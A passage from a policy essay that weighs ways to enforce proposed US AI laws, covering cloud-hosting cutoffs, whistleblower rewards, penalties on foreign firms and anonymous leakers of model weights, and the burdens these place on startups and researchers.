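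Cutting off a developer's computing power may be quicker still. If a cloud company makes $2 million a day from hosting a suspended model, the FRONTIER Act's $10 million fine is five times its daily earnings from the model. That fine was too small to deter the developer in the earlier example, but it would give the cloud company a strong reason to stop, and the developer would lose the service whatever its executives wanted. This doesn't work against a company such as Google, which runs its models in its own data centers.

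The nuclear industry's experience also suggests that losing permission to operate can matter more than a fine. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed a record fine of $1.25 million over the sleeping operators at Peach Bottom. Replacing the plant's electricity during its two-year shutdown must have cost far more.

### Catching violations

Officials can easily detect a forbidden service that is open to the public, because they can sign up for it. To detect secret use inside a company, they will often need an employee to come forward. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. At those rates, an engineer who exposed a violation that led to a $300 million fine would receive $30 million to $90 million.

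Foreign companies may be hard to punish even when they are easy to identify. The AI Kill Switch Act would let DHS investigate abroad where the law allows, but a US court can't seize money that a company keeps in another country. European regulators have had this trouble with Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company that says EU law doesn't apply to it. After fines from several other countries failed to change its behavior, the Dutch data protection authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024 and said it would look into holding the directors personally responsible.

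Personal liability can be more effective than a fine that nobody can collect, because an executive facing charges has to avoid every country that might extradite them. US officials can also put a foreign company on an export blacklist or stop American cloud companies and app stores from dealing with it. These measures probably won't influence a company that operates entirely in China with its government's support.

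Anonymous uploaders are the least likely to respond to penalties. Many aren't trying to make money, and someone who shares files carefully over BitTorrent may have very little chance of getting caught. If that chance is 2%, a 10-year sentence amounts to about 10 weeks on average. Prosecutors would do better to focus on the first leak, because before then only employees and approved recipients have the weights, and investigators can sometimes trace a fingerprinted copy back to one of them.

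### Moving abroad and burdening researchers

Moving to another country wouldn't help a company avoid penalties if it still wanted American or European customers, because the FRONTIER Act covers foreign commerce with the United States and the EU's rules apply to anyone who puts a model on the EU market. Critics argue that heavy penalties drive developers abroad, but developers are more likely to withhold products. In 2024, Meta decided not to release a multimodal Llama model in the EU, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment.

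Meta's complaint suggests that unclear rules may deter companies more than large fines do. A company can avoid even a $20 million daily fine by obeying an order it understands, but it can't plan around a rule whose meaning changes with each official. The objection is more convincing for a developer that only posts weights, because the developer could release them from a country with no such law and Americans could still download them.

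The worry about researchers applies differently to each bill. The AI Kill Switch Act exempts anyone who operates or shares a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial purposes. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said it focuses on "the handful of companies" building the most advanced models. That is true of the act's audits and registration, but its emergency orders could apply to any developer above the 10^26 threshold, whatever its revenue. Few universities could afford to train a model that large, however.

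The Hawley–Blumenthal bill deserves the criticism because it treats anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered model for use in commerce as a developer. A three-person startup that retrained a very large open-weight model and posted the result without joining the testing program would owe at least $1 million a day, the same minimum as a company with billions in revenue. A judge could not reduce that minimum. Replacing it with a maximum, and requiring proof of at least negligence, would protect the startup without helping a large developer that deliberately ignored the law.
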